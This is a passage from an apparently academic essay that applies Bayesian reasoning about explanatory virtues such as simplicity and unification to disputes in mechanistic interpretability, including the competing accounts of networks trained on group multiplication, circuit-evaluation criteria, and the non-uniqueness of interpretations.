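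The witness complicates this account, because learning that someone saw Jake does not help you understand why he took the phone. A defender can answer that Jake's guilt explains the witness's report but not the statistic about men. The paper also tries to avoid the inconsistent beliefs Climenhaga describes by requiring a credence above one half. This works for the urns, because two incompatible hypotheses cannot both be more probable than not, but it fails for the jury considering Mr Boddy's death, where three jointly inconsistent conclusions each have a probability of 2/3.

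The paper uses Hannes Leitgeb's Humean thesis to say what belief requires besides a high credence. On this thesis, a person is justified in believing a claim exactly when she is justified in giving it a stably high credence. Her credence is stable if it stays above the threshold when she supposes anything she does not already believe to be false. In the lottery, her credence that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999, but it drops to 0.5 when she supposes that either ticket 1 or ticket 2 wins, so it is not stable enough for belief.

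Some virtues might then justify belief by making credences more stable. When nineteenth-century astronomers found that Uranus was departing from its predicted orbit, they kept their confidence in Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. The paper suggests that they did so because Newton's theory unified so much that abandoning it would have forced them to revise their beliefs about the tides and all the other planets. It suggests that describing a mechanism can also add stability. A detailed account of how chemicals in smoke damage lung cells is less probable than the bare claim that smoking causes cancer, but it steadies estimates of a smoker's risk. The paper acknowledges that it is harder to show that the detailed account itself has a stable probability, since some discoveries would refute it without refuting the bare claim.

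Stability depends on credences, however. Suppose two astronomers each have a credence of 0.95 in Newton's theory, and both give the odd orbit a probability of 0.1 if the theory is false. One considers undiscovered planets fairly plausible, so she gives the orbit a probability of 0.05 if the theory is true. The other considers them almost impossible and gives it 0.002. After conditionalizing on the orbit, the first has a credence of about 0.90 in Newton's theory and the second about 0.28. The first astronomer's credence was more stable because of the likelihoods she assigned, not because of the theory's unifying power.

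A defender who said that unification ought to make people's credences more stable would be making a form of the prior claim. Two people who conditionalize and have the same credence in a theory can differ in how stable that credence is only if their conditional credences differ, so the defender would be saying which conditional credences are rational. The version of the view that relies on understanding avoids this, because on that version two people with identical credences can differ in what they are justified in believing.

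### Local facts

Norton doubts that explanation plays any distinctive part in scientific inference. He examined standard examples of IBE, hoping to find what makes good explanations such powerful evidence, but found that the support for the favoured theory came from the weaknesses of its competitors.

On his account, scientists begin by preferring one theory to another, either because the evidence contradicts the other or because the other needs extra assumptions for which there is no evidence. He calls the second problem an "evidential debt". When Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for an oddity in Mercury's orbit, he stressed that he had needed no special hypothesis. A rival theory that accounted for it with an unseen planet would need evidence that the planet existed. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier had this kind of debt when they proposed an eighth planet to explain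 the orbit of Uranus, and the discovery of Neptune later supplied the evidence.

To go from preferring a theory to believing it, scientists must also presume that no better theory remains to be found. Norton says they often leave this assumption unstated because it is so hard to justify. He thinks philosophers overlook the difficulty because they rely on examples of human action, such as bootprints in fresh snow, where no other explanation is credible. The crumbs on the kitchen table are a similar case. By contrast, when cosmologists attributed faint radiation from all over the sky to the Big Bang, it was far from obvious that no other theory could account for it.

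If Norton is right, each inference depends on facts about its own subject, and no general rule covers them all. He quotes Timothy Day and Harold Kincaid, who wrote in 1994 that appeals to the best explanation are "implicit appeals to substantive empirical assumptions". Elliott Sober takes a similar view of simplicity, which he thinks matters for different reasons in different biological problems.

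Simplicity is a good guide in the case of gravity. Physicists could suppose that gravity follows the same law everywhere, or that the law changes in places where nobody has measured it. Both hypotheses fit every measurement so far. Physicists can reasonably favour the simpler one if they already have reason to think that forces do not vary haphazardly from place to place. Cabrera argues that without such a reason, a hypothesis would not be more probable merely because it describes a more orderly world.

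Simplicity misleads in the genetics of common diseases. The genetic influence on diabetes, cancer and schizophrenia typically comes from very large numbers of genes, each with a small effect. Woodward observes that it would be very convenient if doctors could predict these diseases from a few genes. A geneticist who knows how many genes are involved should expect a similar disease to involve many too, even though an explanation with two or three would be simpler. But if a disorder passed from parents to children in the proportions expected for a single gene, the same geneticist would have good reason to favour the simpler explanation.

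Counting assumptions is unreliable for the same reason. A theory that needs ten independent assumptions, each with a probability of 0.99, has about a 90 per cent chance that all ten are true. A rival that needs only one assumption does worse if that assumption has a probability of 0.5. Comparing the two requires knowing how plausible the assumptions are, and that depends on the subject. The same goes for unification. Cabrera points out that an international conspiracy would give bread prices in Britain and sea levels in Venice a common cause, but nobody should believe in it.

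Sober argues that simplicity's record in science looks good only because people remember the elegant theories that succeeded, such as Einstein's, and forget the many that failed. Testing whether the record supports simplicity as a general guide would require comparing the successes with the failures, and Cabrera knows of no adequate study that does so.

Lange agrees that virtues count as evidence only given suitable background beliefs, but he thinks some of those beliefs are irreducibly about explanation. In the gravity and gene cases, this disagreement makes little practical difference, since both sides would recommend the same credences. The local view is less satisfactory when there are no more background facts to rely on. Physicists' knowledge of forces in the places they have measured supports conclusions about other places only if the physicists' first priors allow it, as with the sample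 of smokers. Someone who thinks explanatory considerations limit first priors can therefore still accept the local view of working scientists' inferences.

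## Two explanations of networks trained on group multiplication

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the internal parts and steps by which a trained neural network produces its outputs. They often have few background facts to rely on, because nobody designed the mechanism they want to explain. In one dispute, two teams studied the same kind of network, which had learned to multiply the elements of a mathematical group, and described two different algorithms. Later researchers found structure that both teams had missed.

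### Shuffling three cards

A group is a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements into another element of the set. The rule must be associative, one element (the identity) must leave the others unchanged, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. For example, the six ways of rearranging three cards form a group. Combining two rearrangements means doing one and then the other, and the identity is to leave the cards alone. The order matters, since swapping the first two cards and then the last two moves the first card to third place, but doing the swaps in the opposite order moves it to second place.

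We can sort the shuffles by where they send the first card. Two leave it in first place, two send it to second and two send it to third. The two that leave it in first place form a subgroup, because doing one after the other still leaves the first card where it was. The three pairs are cosets of this subgroup. A coset is the set we get by combining each member of a subgroup with one fixed element.

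We can also describe the shuffles with matrices. If we number the corners of an equilateral triangle, each shuffle corresponds to a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2 × 2 matrix can describe. Doing one shuffle after another corresponds to multiplying their matrices. An assignment of matrices with this property is called a representation, and it is irreducible if it doesn't break up into smaller ones. The shuffles also have a one-dimensional "sign" representation, which is 1 for shuffles made of an even number of swaps and −1 for those made of an odd number.

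The disputed networks were mostly trained on S5, the group formed by the 120 possible shuffles of five cards. The input is one of the 14,400 ordered pairs of shuffles, and the correct output is the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing both in order. Each hidden neuron adds a number that depends on the first shuffle to a number that depends on the second, then outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The output weights turn the neurons' outputs into a score for each of the 120 possible answers, and the network's answer is the one with the highest score. The trained networks were almost always right, even about pairs that were not in their training data, so they had not just memorized a table.

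### What the two accounts predict

On the representation account, the input weights contain the matrices for the two shuffles, and the hidden neurons multiply them. The output weights then multiply the result by the inverse of each candidate answer's matrix and take the trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries. With three cards, the right answer gives the identity matrix, whose trace is 2. The three candidates that differ from the right answer by one swap score 0, and the two that differ by a rotation of all three cards score −1.

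On the coset account, each neuron tests for one fact about the answer. For example, a neuron might test whether the combined shuffle sends the first card to third place. It adds two numbers, one for each shuffle. The first number is 2, 0 or −2, depending on whether the first shuffle sends the first card to first, second or third place. The second number is −2, 0 or 2, depending on whether the second shuffle moves the card in first, second or third place to third. The numbers sum to zero exactly when the first shuffle puts the card in the place from which the second shuffle moves it to third. The neuron outputs only positive sums, so a partner with the signs reversed responds to the negative ones. At least one of the pair therefore fires whenever the first card does not end in third place, and the output weights then lower the score of every answer that puts it there. With a pair of neurons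 for each of the nine combinations of starting and finishing place, the right answer is the only one whose score is not lowered.

| Part of the network | Representation account | Coset account |
|---|---|---|
| Input weights | Entries of the two shuffles' matrices | The same number for every shuffle in a coset |
| Hidden neurons | Entries of the product's matrix | Zero when the answer is in a particular coset |
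| Output scores | The trace for each candidate | How many cosets the candidate shares with the right answer |

The output scores barely help to decide between the accounts, so one has to look inside the network. With three cards, the number of cards that the candidate and the right answer send to the same place is also the number of the nine tests' cosets that they share, and the trace is always one less than this number.

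### The evidence from each side

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed the representation account. It generalizes an algorithm that Neel Nanda and others had found in networks trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. They offered four lines of evidence from a network trained on S5:

- Output scores: traces from two representations, the sign and a four-dimensional one called the standard representation, accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in the scores.
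- Weights: the input weights could have varied in 120 independent ways but used only 17, which is one for the sign and 16 for the entries of a 4 × 4 matrix.
- Neurons: of the 128 hidden neurons, 7 dealt with the sign, 119 dealt with the standard representation and 2 never fired. The product's matrices could be recovered from the neurons' outputs almost exactly.
- Deletions: the product's standard matrix accounted for only 11.3 per cent of the variation in the 119 neurons, but deleting that part made the network worse than random guessing. Deleting what the account treats as noise did no harm.

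They reported the same algorithm in networks trained on seven groups, though the representations the networks learned varied from run to run. Their account did not explain how neurons that only add numbers and cut off negative sums could multiply two matrices, except in the one-dimensional case. It also did not explain why the networks learned the standard representation much more often than another representation of the same size.

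Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same set-up and reached a different conclusion. They trained 128 networks on five cards and 100 on six, and searched every subgroup for the one whose cosets best fitted each neuron. For over 99.2 per cent of neurons, the neuron's numbers varied less within cosets than across all shuffles, and for most of these they hardly varied within a coset. Removing the neurons that did not fit left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-card networks. The output weights of neurons that matched the same coset had an average correlation of 0.81. The correlation was about zero for neurons that matched only the same type of subgroup, although these neurons often drew on the same representation.

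Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the networks stored or multiplied matrices, apart from the sign. They argued that most of the evidence for the representation account fits cosets equally well. They also tested their own account by altering the trained networks. For example, it implies that reversing the signs of both sets of input numbers should do no harm, because numbers that cancelled will still cancel, but that reversing only one set should ruin performance. Both predictions were correct. Another change, making each neuron output the absolute value of its sum, reduced the network's loss, a measure of error that also reflects its confidence. Stander and colleagues called this improvement "a very strange property" that the representation account does not predict.

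In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tried the same changes on networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are the whole group and the identity alone, so the coset account cannot apply.

| Change to the network | Accuracy on S5 (Stander and colleagues) | Accuracy modulo 53 (Wu and colleagues) |
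|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the two sets of input numbers | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the signs of one set | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both sets | 100% | 99.69% |
| Output the size of negative sums | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise centred on 1 | 88% | 49.8% |
| Add noise centred on −1 | 98% | 83.2% |

Every change had the same kind of effect on both groups. Wu and colleagues also explain the strange property. A neuron's output is half its sum plus half the absolute value of its sum. The half-sums cancel across the network, so replacing each neuron's output with the absolute value of its sum roughly doubles the scores, which makes a network that is already right more confident. Chughtai and colleagues regard modular addition as a special case of their algorithm, so these results give little reason to prefer cosets to representations.

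### The corners of the triangle

Wu and colleagues then looked at which combinations of matrix entries the neurons use. The triangle illustrates what they found. With corner 2 at the top, corner 1 at the bottom right and corner 3 at the bottom left, the horizontal positions of corners 1, 2 and 3, measured from the centre, are in the ratio 1 to 0 to −1, or 2, 0 and −2 on a suitable scale. These are the numbers in the coset neuron above. The neuron's number for a shuffle is the horizontal position to which the shuffle's matrix sends corner 1. The same neuron therefore fits both descriptions. Its numbers come from the matrices of one representation, and they are constant on cosets because two shuffles that send corner 1 to the same place give the same number.

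Wu and colleagues call the three corners a ρ-set, a set of points that the matrices of a representation ρ only rearrange. For the standard representation of S5, the ρ-set consists of five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space.

Neither earlier description implies the other. The numbers 5, 1 and 0 would also be constant on cosets and cancel in the right places, but they do not sum to zero, so they cannot be the corners' positions along any line through the centre. The coset account doesn't explain why networks avoid such numbers. Conversely, the trace comes from the matrices but is not constant on cosets. It is 2 for leaving the cards alone and 0 for swapping the last two, though both shuffles leave the first card in place. Wu and colleagues proved that any set of input numbers with both properties must come from a ρ-set.

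Wu and colleagues also found that a complete circuit has at least one neuron for every ordered pair of points in the ρ-set, and that all of these neurons measure along the same direction. The standard representation therefore needs at least 25 neurons. The other four-dimensional representation has no ρ-set with fewer than 10 points, so it needs at least 100 of the 128 available. This explains why networks learn the standard representation more often. The sizes of the smallest ρ-sets also rank the other representations correctly by frequency, whereas their dimensions do not. Wu and colleagues already knew the frequencies but had not used them to construct the account.

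Even the disagreement about matrix multiplication may be partly about how to describe the same neurons. Suppose each of the nine tests for three cards gave exactly 0 when silent and 1 when firing. Arranged in a 3 × 3 grid, with a row for each starting place and a column for each finishing place, these values would form the matrix for the combined shuffle with the 0s and 1s exchanged. A researcher could therefore find either the product's matrix or coset tests in the same neurons. Real neurons fire with varying strength, so the match is less exact, but this overlap may explain why one team could recover the product's matrices from neurons in which the other saw only cosets.

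### From an explanation to a guarantee

Finding more structure does not show that a network works the way an explanation describes. Wu and colleagues tested their explanation with a compact proof, a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). Such a proof uses an explanation to prove that a network's accuracy is at least a certain figure, with less computation than checking every input would take.

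Gross and colleagues trained 151 small networks to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks gave most weight to the largest number and copied it to the output. Checking all 16.8 million inputs showed that their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent. A proof that used part of this explanation guaranteed 95.3 per cent with about four million times fewer arithmetic operations than this check. A proof that relied more heavily on the explanation reduced the number of operations by a further factor of 16, but guaranteed only 70.2 per cent. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. The main obstacle was unexplained noise, because a proof must allow for small errors combining in the worst possible way, even if they almost cancel in practice.

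For group multiplication, the proof has four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealized network that follows it exactly.
2. Find the margin by which the idealized network's right answer beats the runner-up.
3. Calculate the most by which the real network's scores could depart from the idealized ones.
4. Count the pairs of inputs for which the margin is larger than the possible departure. The real network must get all of these right.

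If the margin is 10 points, for example, and the departures could reduce it by at most 6, the right answer still scores highest. If they could reduce it by 12, the proof cannot count that pair as correct, even if the network gets it right. A false explanation therefore produces a guarantee that is low but still true.

With the ρ-set account, the second step takes very little computation. The account implies that a candidate's score depends only on how the candidate differs from the right answer, not on which pair of shuffles the network received. The margin is therefore the same for every pair, so one run of the idealized network is enough to find it.

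Wu and colleagues applied this to 100 networks trained on S5. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.20 seconds for checking every pair of inputs, and the advantage grows with the size of the group. It guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the networks. The average guarantee was 50.4 per cent, because it was close to 100 per cent for about half of the networks and zero for most of the rest. Inspection showed that another 45 networks did not fit the account, because either their neurons measured along different directions or some pairs of points had no neuron. The average guarantee for the other 55 was 91.7 per cent.

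Wu and colleagues could not derive a guarantee from the coset account for any network. The representation account did not explain what the hidden neurons do, and they could not derive a useful guarantee from it either. They do not treat this as a refutation. The coset account doesn't specify the exact numbers on each coset, so their proof had to assume the worst case, and a more generous translation of the account might have given a better guarantee. All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier teams reported, including those that the ρ-set account could not explain.

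A high guarantee is therefore much stronger evidence than a low one. A badly wrong explanation is very unlikely to yield a high guarantee, since the proof has to cover every difference between the idealized network and the real one. A true but incomplete explanation is quite likely to yield a guarantee of zero. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. But the running time doesn't include the work of finding the explanation, and there is no practical need for a faster way to check 14,400 pairs. The account also did worse on another group, the 60 even shuffles of five cards, where 78 per cent of the networks did not fit it.

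### Later work

Some later work makes cosets look more general than Wu and colleagues allowed. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) started from the hypothesis that networks use the Chinese remainder theorem, by which, for example, the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 determine a number from 0 to 14. It found that the networks instead often relied on "approximate cosets", which work like cosets but are not exact. The paper proposes that these link modular addition and shuffles. If it is right, the comparison with addition modulo 53 is less decisive, because a network can use something like cosets even when the group has no exact ones. *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* (2026) probed trained networks for basic concepts of group theory and reports signs of subgroups, although the training data contained no information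 about them. This could fit both earlier accounts, since a network can contain information that it does not use.

Other work supports the role of representations. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, training drives every neuron towards a single irreducible representation and reduces its coefficients to pairs of vectors aligned across the layers. Wu and colleagues had observed both patterns in their networks. The theorem covers networks that square each neuron's sum and train on every pair, which the disputed networks did not do. It also does not establish that the vectors form a ρ-set, so it does not prove the coset half of the unified account. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) extends the representation account to multiplication modulo certain numbers, which is not a group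 because some elements have no inverse. Modulo 6, for example, nothing multiplied by 2 gives 1, but 2 and 4 on their own form a group with 4 as the identity. In a network trained on this kind of task, separate representations for separate parts of the input explained a substantial fraction of the output scores.

There has been a similar dispute over whether networks trained on modular addition learn two distinct circuits, known as the Clock and the Pizza. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) objects that researchers have put much more effort into reverse-engineering particular algorithms than into systematically comparing what different networks have learned.

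### Odds of three to one

Suppose a researcher in 2023 divides her credence between the two original accounts, favoring the representation account 3 to 1 because it is simpler. It uses one recipe for every finite group, while the coset account needs a different list of subgroups for each. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

First she learns that the network improves when it outputs the absolute value of negative sums. If this result has a probability of 0.9 on both accounts, it supports neither over the other, and her odds stay at 3 to 1 in favor of the simpler account.

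Then she learns that the neurons' numbers are constant on cosets. If this has a probability of 0.9 on the coset account and 0.09 on the representation account, the odds of the representation account to the coset account become 3 × 0.09 to 1 × 0.9, or 3 to 10. Her credence in the coset account rises from 1/4 to 10/13, or about 0.77, so this one result is enough to make her prefer the coset account even though it is less simple.

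Finally, she learns that each neuron draws on a single representation. The coset account doesn't explain this, so suppose the probability of this result is 0.9 on the representation account and 0.09 on the coset account. Her odds return to their starting value of 3 to 1, even though she has seen two results that were each very improbable on one of her hypotheses.

That should make her suspect that the true account is not on her list. Suppose she had started with a credence of 1/9 in a third possibility, that the neurons have both properties, and had divided the rest 3 to 1 as before. If the two results are independent on each account, she gets these figures:

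| Account | Prior | Probability of both results | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representations only | 0.67 | 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081 | 0.33 |
| Cosets only | 0.22 | 0.09 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 0.11 |
| Both | 0.11 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.56 |

The combined account goes from least probable to most probable because of its likelihood, without any extra credence for unification. Her preference for simplicity now matters much less. If she had divided the other 8/9 equally between the first two accounts, her credence in the combined one would still be 0.56. The preference affects only how she divides the remaining 0.44 between those two.

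The two teams' observations also no longer count against each other. Her credence that each neuron draws on one representation is the sum of the first and third rows, which rises from 0.78 to 0.89. Her credence that each neuron's numbers are constant on cosets is the sum of the second and third rows, which rises from 0.33 to 0.67. The two credences add up to more than 1, which is consistent with the probability axioms because both claims can be true. If she had kept treating the claims as rivals, any increase in her credence in one would have required an equal decrease in the other. A bonus for the best explanation would have made this worse, since different accounts may best explain the weights and the algorithm, as happened at different levels in Climenhaga's urns.

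Some of the teams' claims do conflict. Chughtai and colleagues say that the hidden neurons multiply matrices, while Stander and colleagues say they found no evidence of this except for the sign. The researcher can still weigh these claims against each other, but she needs results that are more probable under one than under the other. The patterns in the weights no longer help, because she would expect both patterns if the weights come from a ρ-set.

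## Choosing between mechanistic explanations that fit equally well

In the group-multiplication dispute, researchers examined the weights more closely and found a better account than either of the first two. Often, though, several accounts of a network pass every test that researchers apply. The likelihoods are then equal or nearly equal, so researchers have to choose between the accounts by running a more demanding test, by relying on their priors, or by considering what they want to use the account for.

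### Three tests for a circuit

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that is said to perform some task. A standard task for language models is indirect object identification. Given "When Ana and Ben went to the shop, Ben gave a coin to", the model should continue with "Ana". Researchers look for the attention heads responsible, which are components that carry information from one word to another. They test a proposed circuit by switching off components and measuring a score, such as how strongly the model favours the right name. *Evaluating Explanations*, by Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, describes three criteria:

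- Faithfulness: the circuit on its own scores about the same as the whole model.
- Completeness: if researchers switch off any part of the circuit, what remains of the circuit still scores about the same as what remains of the whole model.
- Minimality: every component matters. For each one, there is some set of the others such that, once that set is off, switching off the component too changes the circuit's score substantially.

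Suppose a model has three heads. It answers correctly if either A or B is working, and C does nothing.

| Circuit | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A, B and C | Yes | Yes | No |

A circuit containing only head A is faithful but not complete. Switching A off leaves the circuit with no heads, but the whole model still answers correctly through head B. The completeness test therefore detects backup components that a faithfulness test misses. But it covers every subset of the circuit, and a circuit of 20 heads has over a million, so in practice researchers can only approximate the test. The criteria can also conflict, and sometimes no circuit satisfies all three.

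Sometimes several circuits pass all three tests. Suppose instead that heads A and B each add 1 to the score and head C subtracts 1, so the whole model scores 1. Head A alone also scores 1. Switching it off leaves its circuit at 0 and the rest of the model at 1 − 1 = 0, so head A passes each test perfectly. Head B does too, as do the three heads together.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

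In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that pass such tests in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched in two ways, which correspond to the field's two main strategies.

In their first approach, Méloux and colleagues looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when the rest is removed, and then interpreted each neuron as a logic gate. The same neuron can have several interpretations. If it outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are, it is an OR gate if a researcher sets the threshold between 0 and 1, and an AND gate if the threshold is between 1 and 2. Either interpretation is acceptable if it fits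 the rest of the circuit. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 interpretations each.

In the second, they began with an algorithm and looked for neurons that match its steps. One algorithm for XOR computes "a or b" and "a and b", and outputs 1 if the first is true and the second false. If both inputs are 1, it outputs 0. But replacing its value for "a and b" with 0, the value from an input where only b is 1, changes the output to 1. If certain neurons carry that value, making the same replacement in them should change the network's output in the same way. Researchers call this replacement an interchange intervention. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and found 159 ways of matching them to neurons that passed every such test, including some for each algorithm.

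As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

Not all of these explanations are rivals. A perfect circuit shows that part of the network can compute XOR by itself, and many parts may be able to do so. Two circuits conflict as explanations only if each comes with the further claim that the whole network relies on it and not on the other. The first search tests something like faithfulness but not completeness, so a stricter test would probably eliminate many of the 85. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal justification for leaving components out.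 The 159 matches are harder to dismiss, because they passed interventions on the network itself.

Choosing the simplest explanation would not solve the problem either. Méloux and colleagues report that sparsity did not single out one explanation, and they doubt that anyone should reject a quite different account because it needs one more neuron. A calculation with invented numbers supports them. Suppose that exactly one of the 85 circuits is the right one, and that 1 of them has five connections, 10 have six and 74 have seven. If each extra connection halves a circuit's prior, their relative weights are:

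- Five connections: 1 × 1 = 1
- Six connections: 10 × 0.5 = 5
- Seven connections: 74 × 0.25 = 18.5

The simplest circuit is more probable than any other circuit, but its probability is only 1/24.5, or about 4 per cent, so a researcher who reported it as the explanation would almost certainly be wrong.

### Language models

Researchers can't list every explanation of a large language model, but they can search parts of one. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of the neuron groups that a typical demonstration would report in pretrained models from three families. Alternative explanations were common for low-confidence answers and less common for high-confidence ones. So the problem also occurs outside toy networks, though its severity seems to vary from one answer to the next.

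Two other papers disagree about how much the alternatives matter. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs while keeping the task the same, and found circuits with different components that were functionally interchangeable in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices researchers make during the analysis, and found circuits that were not interchangeable. Both results could be right, since the papers varied different things. A researcher who finds interchangeable circuits can be confident of the function they share and stay neutral about the components. If the circuits are not interchangeable, at least one of them misdescribes what the model does, and the difference may come from the researcher's choices.

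One response is to make the search for circuits more stable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that swapping the examples that represent a concept for equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit, and proposes a method with guarantees against this. A result that changes with the wording of the examples is poor evidence about the model, but a stable method can still be biased and return the same wrong circuit every time.

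Finding the right circuit in one network is also only weak evidence about the circuit in another. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) trained 30 networks to track whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s so far, and all reached 100 per cent accuracy. In a test based on interchange interventions, the smallest set of units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a way to detect whether two models share an interpretation without first interpreting either.

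### Tests that any algorithm can pass

Matching an algorithm's steps to single neurons is often too restrictive, because a network may spread one quantity over many neurons. Researchers therefore let a mathematical function, an alignment map, translate the network's activations into new variables, and match the algorithm to those. Most use linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the space of activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that restriction. They proved that any network then matches any algorithm for its task perfectly, given five assumptions:

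1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. No layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, some pattern of activations would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof works because the second assumption lets a complicated enough map identify the input from the activations. Whatever the network does, the map can then compute what the algorithm would do and select activations that make the network give that answer.

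Sutter and colleagues found the same effect in practice. In a small network that had learned to compare two pairs of inputs, linear maps matched an algorithm well in the early layers and much worse in the third, which seemed to show where the network stored the relevant information. With non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. A non-linear map also achieved a match of over 80 per cent in a network with random weights. On indirect object identification, they obtained perfect matches in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. One model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a powerful enough map gave nearly perfect matches from the start of training.

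A researcher can treat this as a problem about likelihoods. Suppose her credence that a network uses a certain algorithm is 0.3. With linear maps, she thinks a nearly perfect match has a probability of 0.8 if the network uses the algorithm and 0.1 if it does not. Finding such a match raises her credence to 0.24/0.31, or about 0.77. With unrestricted maps, a match is certain either way, so finding one leaves her credence at 0.3.

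A map's simplicity matters because a simple map could easily have failed. This argument doesn't require giving simple hypotheses a higher prior, but it does depend on how we think networks store information. If the network stores the relevant quantity non-linearly, a linear map may fail even though the network uses the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade off a map's complexity against its accuracy, and advise deciding case by case. In their experiments, the linear maps followed the model's performance more closely than the other maps did, so they lean towards the view that the information is linear, though they say they cannot justify this formally. Even the linear maps sometimes matched the algorithm better than the model performed the task, so they too may have learned part of the task.

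A more promising test is to try an alignment map on sentences with names it wasn't trained on. The map should still work if it tracks a real step in the model's computation, but not if it has memorized a set of answers, so success with new names would be much better evidence than success with familiar ones. When Sutter and colleagues ran this test, the match was poor.

### Readable features in random networks

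Random networks have also exposed a weakness in a popular method that does not begin with an algorithm. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few items from a large dictionary. Each item, or latent, is supposed to represent something recognizable, such as economic development. Researchers often have a language model describe each latent from passages that activate it, then test whether a language model can use the description to tell correctly highlighted words from wrongly highlighted ones.

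In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the method to models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and to copies of them with random weights. The trained and random models often had similar scores, particularly the larger ones. The scores fell to about chance when Heap and colleagues replaced each word with fresh random numbers every time it appeared, so the similarity was not because anything would pass the test.

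A latent that responds to the word "small" is easy to describe, and a random network can have one because its activations still depend on the input word. Latents in random models tended to respond to one word or very few. In trained models, latents in the later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some of these still had accurate descriptions. Heap and colleagues claim that a high average score is not enough to show that a latent reflects something the model has learned, but they do not claim that autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models. An accurate description of a latent that responds to many different words is better evidence of learning, because it is rarer in random models.

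### A framework of explanatory virtues

*Evaluating Explanations* proposes a general answer to such problems. To count as a mechanistic explanation, an account must be about the model rather than the system around it, refer to things that exist inside the model, give a continuous chain of causes, and make testable predictions. Researchers should then choose among the qualifying accounts by their explanatory virtues, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi define as properties that reliably indicate truth.

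That definition makes it true by stipulation that the virtues indicate truth, so the substantive claim is that the properties on their list qualify. For this they mostly refer readers to Samuel Schindler's book *Theoretical Virtues in Science* (2018). But they also give most of the properties a mathematical definition, which makes it possible to check how each one could affect a credence:

| Property | Definition | How it can matter |
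|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Probability of the data given the explanation | It is the likelihood |
| Descriptiveness, co-explanation | The parts of accuracy that come from single facts and from links between facts | Likelihood |
| Precision, power, unification | How far the explanation narrows down what to expect | Likelihood, after its predictions succeed |
| Fruitfulness | Probability of data that nobody had when devising the explanation | Likelihood once the data arrive, and usefulness |
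| Prior | Probability given background theory | It is the prior |
| Consistency | No contradictions | Prior, which is 0 for a contradiction |
| Lawfulness | Appeal to general principles about networks | Prior, if the principles are well supported |
| Simplicity | Few entities, a short description or a short program | Prior, if there is reason to expect simple mechanisms, and usefulness |
| Falsifiability | Testable predictions | Usefulness, since researchers can then look for evidence |
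| Causal mechanism | A step-by-step chain of causes | Usefulness, since added detail cannot make a claim more probable |
| Being hard to vary | No small edit improves the balance of accuracy and simplicity | Likelihood and prior together |

When several explanations fit the data equally well, the virtues that work through likelihood cannot separate them. The choice then depends on simplicity, lawfulness and the rest of the prior. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that current methods rarely appeal to general laws, so the choice has to depend mostly on simplicity.

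The last entry in the table is a combination of others. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation hard to vary if it is at a local peak of this quantity:

log(accuracy) − complexity

If complexity is measured in bits, logarithms are to base 2, and each extra bit halves the prior, then log-likelihood minus complexity equals the logarithm of prior times likelihood, apart from a constant. An explanation is therefore hard to vary when no small edit would make it more probable. Two very different explanations can both be hard to vary, and this property does not show which is more probable. Anyone who counts accuracy, simplicity and being hard to vary as three virtues, and prefers the explanation with more of them, also counts some merits twice.

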